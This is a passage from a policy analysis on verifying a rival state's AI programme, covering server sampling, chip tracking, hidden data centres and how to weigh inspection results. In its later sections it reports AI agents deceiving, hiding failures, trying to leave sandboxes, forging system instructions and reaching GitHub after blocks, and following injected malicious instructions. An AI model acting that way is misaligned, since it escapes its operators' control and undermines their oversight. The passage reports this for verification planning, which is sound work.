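A large site may have 10,000 servers, and inspectors can't take all of them apart. Suppose that B has altered d of the site's N servers so that their records are false. The inspectors choose n servers at random, so any particular altered server escapes inspection with probability 1 − n/N. If the escapes are roughly independent, all d altered servers escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the chance of a complete miss that A is willing to accept, gives

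n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Nuclear inspectors use the same approximation. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered server, b is 0.05.

| Altered servers among 10,000 | AI chips in them, at eight per server | Servers to inspect | Servers to inspect if the check notices only half of alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 295 | 590 |
| 10 | 80 | About 2,600 | About 5,200 |
| 1 | 8 | 9,500 | Not achievable in one inspection |

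Sampling can therefore find large violations with few inspections, but it is nearly useless for finding very small ones. The number of inspections needed depends mostly on the share of servers altered. If B altered 1 per cent of the servers, A would need to inspect about 260 at a site with 1,000 and about 300 at a site with 100,000.

The formula assumes that the inspectors' list contains every server, and that B can't predict or influence which servers are chosen, or repair one between the choice and the inspection. The inspectors should therefore draw the sample after they arrive and seal the chosen servers immediately. The table's third column also assumes that they recognise every altered server they open, which is optimistic if the alteration is inside a chip. False records could also result from a careless repair, so inspectors who find them should investigate before accusing B.

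### Where the chips are

Sampling declared servers doesn't help find undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to concentrate on tracking chips and rely less on spotting data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a search for very large buildings may miss it. Chips, though, come from a few factories. If A and its allies record each new chip when it leaves the factory and check on it until it is destroyed, a hidden site becomes much harder to supply.

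A could work out a chip's rough location by timing its answers to signals from servers whose positions A knows. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 500 kilometres each way, so the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. B can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but it can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine could then answer in its place. The weak physical protection of current chips is therefore a problem here too.

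*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also considers video inspection, in which an auditor watches remotely and tells someone at the data centre where to point the camera. It rates the technique as relatively established but relatively invasive. Video would help an exporting state that has only one officer for a whole region. The auditor should choose the racks and ask for serial numbers during the call, because B could record a general tour in advance.

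Tracking new chips does nothing about those that have already disappeared. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time. At the upper end of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the missing chips reached China.

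Many buyers of smuggled chips probably want to run ordinary services on better hardware, not supply a secret programme. But B's government can't declare chips it doesn't know about, and owners who broke the law to get them will hesitate to come forward. A could offer an amnesty for chips that their owners register by a certain date. This would reward some smugglers, but A may value a complete list more than punishing them.

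### How large a hidden site could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares methods for finding undeclared sites and examines at what size each stops working.

| Source | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | The owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced | Perhaps a million chips remain unaccounted for, and an owner's name may not give a location |
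| Smuggling estimates | The approximate number of chips that escaped export controls | Whether anyone has gathered them in one place |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Factories and cryptocurrency mines look similar, and A needs the power company's cooperation |
| Satellite images | The cooling equipment of sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
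| Human sources | The purpose of a project as well as its location | Smaller projects involve fewer people who might talk |

Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

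That test may make the search sound easier than it is, because recognising a data centre in a picture is simpler than finding one somewhere in a large country. Epoch AI starts with news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then studies permits and company documents, according to its *Methodology*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that these methods had located sites holding only 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, although Epoch was looking only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Epoch also says that even when it analyses a building perfectly, the user's identity is sometimes secret.

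A can still use images to check what B says. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of sites in the Emirates and Memphis with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies at both. A could ask B to explain any inconsistency it found. A could also compare B's total supply of computing power with its known use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply by counting chips from every source, and a companion article estimates how much compute the country's models must need. If supply were far larger than known use, something might be hidden, but the errors in both estimates could easily exceed a secret site's 100,000 chips.

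All these limits get worse if B is trying to hide data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They use the million or so unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on any hidden cluster. The 10,000 to 100,000 range is probably the best published estimate of how large a programme could stay hidden, but it is based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

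*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case and finds that a state could in principle train a model on 100,000 H100s underwater. The biggest obstacle is maintenance, since chips often fail during large training runs and somebody has to replace them. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and may be easier to find once they are running, but their construction is harder to notice. In both cases, A's best chance of finding the site may come from the contractors and maintenance crews.

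### How long it would have to stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how long a site could escape notice. The time B would need is easier to calculate. The table uses the same H100 speed and 40 per cent utilisation as the earlier calculation for the November chip rule.

| Hidden H100s | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24 operations) | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | A run of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
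| 1,000 | 4 months | 1 year 8 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 2 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 6 days | 10 months |

Suppose A has a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering the site. The chance that the site stays secret for ten months would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Over eight years it would be below 1 per cent. A could also discover the site during construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If construction took two years, with the same monthly chance of discovery, B's chance of finishing the ten-month run in secret would fall to about 17 per cent.

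The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and no one outside the intelligence services could give a reliable number. The calculation suggests that a state with 10,000 hidden chips would struggle to build a frontier model from scratch. But B may not need to, because it could train a model openly at a declared site and then copy the weights to a secret one, where a few hundred chips might be enough to run many agents. A security audit of the declared site would not show who could steal that copy or what those agents could reach. The register of copies is therefore very important, and A should ask for records of every authorised transfer.

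B has less reason to hide under vetting than under a ban, because a declared programme that passes can continue. It might still keep a site secret if it expected to fail or feared that A would use the list of declared sites to choose targets for sabotage. Baker and colleagues note that a similar danger didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. But those bases, unlike data centres, gave their owners a way to retaliate.

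### Research that fits on one server

The research behind large training runs may leave almost no traces, even though the runs themselves leave many. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on research that makes AI more capable. He cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of those methods using less computing power than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 operations in total.

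Eight H100s fit in one server and, at the speed assumed above, could perform 10^21 operations in less than four days. They would use roughly 8 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens, which is too little for satellites or power companies to detect. If the server stood in a declared data centre with 10,000 others, inspectors would have to open about 9,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters in the world.

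Even if inspectors found the server, they might not recognise the research, because a small experiment to improve a medical model can look very much like one that would improve every model.

Two things make the problem less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect. Also, few people can do frontier research. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands overall, few enough for intelligence services to follow the most important ones.

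AI systems may soon remove the second of these obstacles for B. If they can do the research themselves, B needs only chips and a capable model. A secret project would then have few employees who could report it, and its AI agents might be working without containment. A would fear both the secrecy and the automated research, which was one of its possible triggers for demanding entry. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, especially once AI systems can do most research.

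Scher lists 28 possible measures and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects. The United States already pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the money regulators collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher in B would take a much greater risk than an American reporting fraud, so Scher suggests that a whistleblower's family could receive asylum too. B might see such an offer as an attempt to recruit spies, but it would be more acceptable if both countries agreed to it and limited the reports to violations of the agreement.

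For declared laboratories, Scher favours automated review of code and of the work that AI systems do. The software would report only signs of forbidden research, and a person would look at the details only if necessary. He also considers permanent inspectors, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at nuclear power stations since 1978. Some of his other options, such as monitoring software on researchers' devices and lie-detector tests, could do a lot of harm if a government used them to suppress dissent, as Scher himself warns. Scientists also haven't shown that lie detectors are reliable enough for screening.

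Vetting doesn't require a ban on research, so A can use a narrower check. Scher suggests reviewing the methods used in large training runs on monitored clusters. B's secret researchers would probably want to use their discoveries in those runs, since a small hidden site has too little compute to exploit them fully. If a method appears in a large run and B's declared laboratories have no record of the experiments behind it, A can ask where B developed it.

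## Judging the findings and deciding what to tolerate

However thoroughly A vets B, it can only estimate how likely B is to be complying. An audit, power readings and a chip inventory with small discrepancies can make it unlikely that B is hiding something serious, but they can't rule it out. Baker and colleagues give the example of concluding that a state is 90 per cent likely to be complying. A then has to decide whether that probability is high enough.

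### What a clean result is worth

Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is concealing something serious, such as a second laboratory or falsified logs. Suppose also that the vetting catches 80 per cent of programmes that are concealing something and raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of those that aren't. Out of 1,000 such programmes, 200 would be concealing something, and the vetting would catch 160 of them and miss 40. It would clear 760 of the 800 honest programmes and raise false alarms about the other 40. A clean result would therefore leave a 5 per cent chance of concealment, because 40 of the 800 clean results would be wrong. An alarm would be right 80 per cent of the time, or in 160 cases out of 200.

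In general, let p be A's suspicion beforehand, d the chance of catching concealment and f the chance of a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of concealment is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

| A's suspicion beforehand | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a trusted ally) | 1% | 46% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 50% (a distrusted rival) | 17% | 94% |

The same clean result therefore reassures A much less about a rival than about an ally. To lower the probability that the rival is concealing something from 50 per cent to 5 in one round, the vetting would have to catch 95 per cent of concealment instead of 80. At 80 per cent, one clean result lowers the probability to 17 per cent, and a second would lower it to about 4, but only if the two rounds fail independently. Whatever fooled the first team will probably fool a second team that uses the same methods,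 so the second round should use different ones. With an ally, an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true, so A should ask for an explanation before it accuses anyone.

If a rival's best hiding place is a cluster that A has only a 20 per cent chance of finding, a clean result lowers A's suspicion from 50 per cent to 46 per cent.

Vetting is still useful to A, which also wants to know whether B's declared laboratory is careless. A can learn a lot about a rival's carelessness through vetting even when it learns little about the rival's secrets. B has its own reasons to keep thieves out, so A's distrust of B's honesty is no reason to expect weaker security at B's laboratory than at an ally's.

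How low the probability has to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. At 5 per cent, A should accept the programme unless wrongly accepting it would do more than 19 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. At 17 per cent, the ratio falls to about five. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and A's initial suspicion is also a guess. A's officials should write down their estimates of both before the inspectors report, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to get the answer they wanted.

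### If B won't open the door

When a state refuses to cooperate with nuclear inspections, other governments can presume it has something to hide. Baker and colleagues mention this option for AI and add that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

How much A should infer from a refusal depends on how often an innocent state would refuse. Suppose that a state with something to hide refuses 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent one refuses 60 per cent of the time because it fears spies. A refusal then raises A's suspicion only from 20 per cent to 27 per cent. Now suppose that the two states have already agreed on the terms of a visit, and an innocent state would refuse only 10 per cent of the time. A refusal then raises A's suspicion from 20 per cent to 69 per cent. A request made without a prior agreement is a poor test, since almost any government would refuse it today.

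Treating the refusal of a visit as a violation in itself seems the better option. A could then stop chip deliveries until the visit takes place, without claiming to know what the site contains.

Governments can infer too much from missing evidence, as they did with Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq cooperate fully with new inspections. Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that resolved few of the open questions. It said it had destroyed anthrax and nerve agent in the early 1990s but couldn't prove it. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament. The United States and Britain treated the gaps in Iraq's account as evidence that it still had the weapons.

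By the time the inspectors left in March, Blix's teams had made 731 inspections at 411 sites. They had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles either, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein had also wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq still had such weapons. In 2005 a US presidential commission criticised intelligence analysts for explaining away the lack of evidence as Iraqi deception. If A counts even a lack of evidence as a sign of guilt, it has no reason to send inspectors.

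A laboratory that has really deleted a dangerous model could end up in Iraq's position, since it can't prove that no copies remain. It would help to let outsiders witness the deletion and keep dated records of it, but A would still have to accept some doubt.

### What governments have learned from released models

Even if B refuses every visit, A can test the models that B's laboratories publish. Two government bodies have done this with Chinese models: CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute.

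Their tests are informative about abilities. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, was only modestly better than the DeepSeek model. The gap has since narrowed, at least for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as an American model released four months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

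The tests also showed how much a developer's own figures can overstate its model's capabilities. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using some tests that weren't public and a set it had committed to in advance.

Chinese developers' models differ so much in their resistance to misuse that a single verdict on all of them would be misleading. In NIST's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task. CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of the publicly known attacks it tried, but the model never refused to help write working attacks on software.

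These results are almost no evidence of how secure the laboratories are. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the scores would have been the same however poorly the developer, Z.ai, protected its unreleased models. Tests related to containment have a similar limit. Researchers at Alibaba found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined of several models to try to leave a sandbox, but they didn't measure whether it succeeded, as Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Anyone who downloads the weights can study that inclination, but whether an attempt succeeds at Z.ai depends on Z.ai's sandboxes. A can use such tests to decide how strong B's containment needs to be, but has to visit the laboratories to find out how strong it is.

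A released model also doesn't show the most that a laboratory can do. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed hacking functions from its latest model before release, and that Alibaba didn't publish the weights of its newest one. The Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. A should welcome this caution, but it will learn less from the models B still releases. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are.

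The absence of reported escapes is weak evidence too. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Reuters counted at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found no such escape in Chinese laboratories' technical papers either. DeepSeek was the most forthcoming. Its paper reported that its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub after DeepSeek had blocked other routes.

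But China's incident-reporting rules don't require laboratories to tell the public. Colville points out that disclosure by the victim, as in the Hugging Face case, is also less reliable there. A would therefore see much the same thing whether or not an escape had happened. The laboratory itself may not know about an escape, as Anthropic took months to find its own cases. The silence should barely change A's estimate, and A shouldn't treat it as proof of a cover-up.

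### Findings that could mean two things

Many findings have both an innocent and a guilty explanation. Researchers noticed that Alibaba's Qwen models contacted Alibaba's servers without permission, which could have looked like spying. Follow-up research suggests that the contact was probably accidental, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

Baker and colleagues suggest responses that A can escalate gradually. A would start by asking B to explain, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the explanation isn't convincing, A could investigate that site more intensively by opening more servers or interviewing more staff. The nuisance of being investigated also gives B a reason to keep good records. Next, B could let the compliance tests reveal more than a yes or no, or let more people read its declarations. Eventually A's inspectors might read B's code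 directly, although B would lose some of its secrets.

In an emergency, A could demand that B switch off some of its chips while the investigation continues. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, which Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off 10,000 H100s would cost about $480,000 a day. A could offer to pay this if its suspicion proved wrong, which would also discourage A from making the demand without good reason. Switching off declared chips would not affect copies of the model elsewhere.

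The last suggestion is a partial penalty. Without one, B could commit a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. A can also reduce this danger by keeping old findings on file. Suppose A initially sees a 20 per cent chance that B is cheating, then makes five findings, each twice as likely if B is cheating as if it is not. One finding raises that chance to only 33 per cent, but all five together raise it to 89 per cent. This works only if the findings are independent. If a single faulty meter produced all five, A should count them as one.

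### What A can decide

A now has to choose, and it may turn out to have misjudged B in either direction.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Cost if B's programme is worse than A thinks | Cost if it is better than A thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept for a fixed term | Minor faults and low suspicion | Theft or escape before the next visit | B goes through another round it didn't need |
| Accept up to a capability limit | Protection is good enough for today's models | B passes the limit between tests | B gives up useful models it could have protected |
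| Require repairs | B admits the faults and can fix them | B fixes the listed faults but keeps the habits that caused them | Some weeks of delay |
| Offer help | B is willing but lacks money or skill | A strengthens a programme it later wants to stop | Wasted money |
| Restrict supply | B refuses access or repairs | B continues with the chips it has, and A sees less of the programme | A punishes an honest developer and encourages it to buy elsewhere |
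| Threaten force | A very dangerous system is close, and other measures have failed | The threat comes too late, because copies already exist elsewhere | A crisis or war over a programme that threatened nobody |

A can combine these decisions. For example, it can accept a programme for six months if the programme stays below a certain capability and B repairs two faults in the first 30 days. But the remedy has to fit the problem, so repairs can help if a laboratory is careless but not if A suspects that B is running a second laboratory.

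Some of these mistakes are much easier to recover from than others. If A wrongly requires repairs, it can apologise. But if A fails to stop B from training a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett argues that governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, which is far harder than restricting training.

A capability limit has the advantage that A can test it, but average scores can be misleading. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, so A should base the limit on a model's best attempts. On another test, Kimi K3 didn't take full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, while the most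 capable models did so in 20 on average. If the tasks were a random sample, a score of zero out of 41 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, so A should set the limit some way below the ability it fears.

The limit for models that B publishes should be lower than the limit for models it only trains.

Restricting supply has had a measurable but moderate effect so far. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Z.ai had allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also reported estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months, from between three and six. Tighter American defences against distillation may account for part of this, so A can't credit it all to the chip rules. Meanwhile, DeepSeek is moving to Huawei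 chips. A delay of a few months is useful if A uses the time to get an agreement, but restrictions alone won't make B's laboratories more secure.

### The slow path from finding to action

The IAEA's experience with Iran suggests that even a clear finding may take years to have consequences. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2003 the IAEA had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. Its board formally found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. Iran announced that April that it had enriched uranium. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December, more than four years after the plant was revealed.

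Britain, France and Germany used part of this delay to negotiate, and Iran suspended enrichment for a while. But a similar delay would be much more dangerous in AI. If openly available models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, several generations of them could appear while governments were still arguing about one laboratory.

A and B should therefore agree beforehand on modest consequences that take effect without another vote. A missed deadline for repairs could suspend chip deliveries, and a second could end A's acceptance of new models. Governments would still have to debate any response as serious as force.

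### Expiry and renewal

A can use similar arithmetic to decide how long its acceptance should last. Suppose a clean result leaves a 5 per cent chance of concealment, and each month an honest B has a 2 per cent chance of starting to conceal something. After six months, the chance of concealment is about 16 per cent. In the ninth month it passes 20 per cent, which was A's starting estimate. With these numbers, a six-month term would be reasonable and a two-year term much too long. B would have to apply for renewal when the term ended.

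Some events should prompt a review before the term ends. The most obvious is the release of a new model, but developers release models too often for a full audit each time to be practical. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. A could repeat only the capability and containment tests for an ordinary new version, and demand a full review if the model exceeded an agreed score or received new access to outside systems.

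A security incident should also lead to a review, not automatic rejection. B could keep its acceptance if it reported the incident on time and fixed the fault, but lose it if A discovered that B had concealed one.

Moving the weights to new machines in the same building is also a change of site, and it is easier to miss than a laboratory's move to a new building. For example, if B's evidence depends on signatures from Nvidia chips, a switch to Huawei chips makes that evidence useless. The agreement should cover changes of hardware, cloud provider and testing contractor too.

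A should define ownership just as carefully. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave it many new owners without necessarily changing who controlled its models. A should care more about who can order the release of the weights, overrule the security team or stop a training run. If a ministry or a new parent company gains any of these powers, A should interview the people who now hold them and repeat the shutdown drill.
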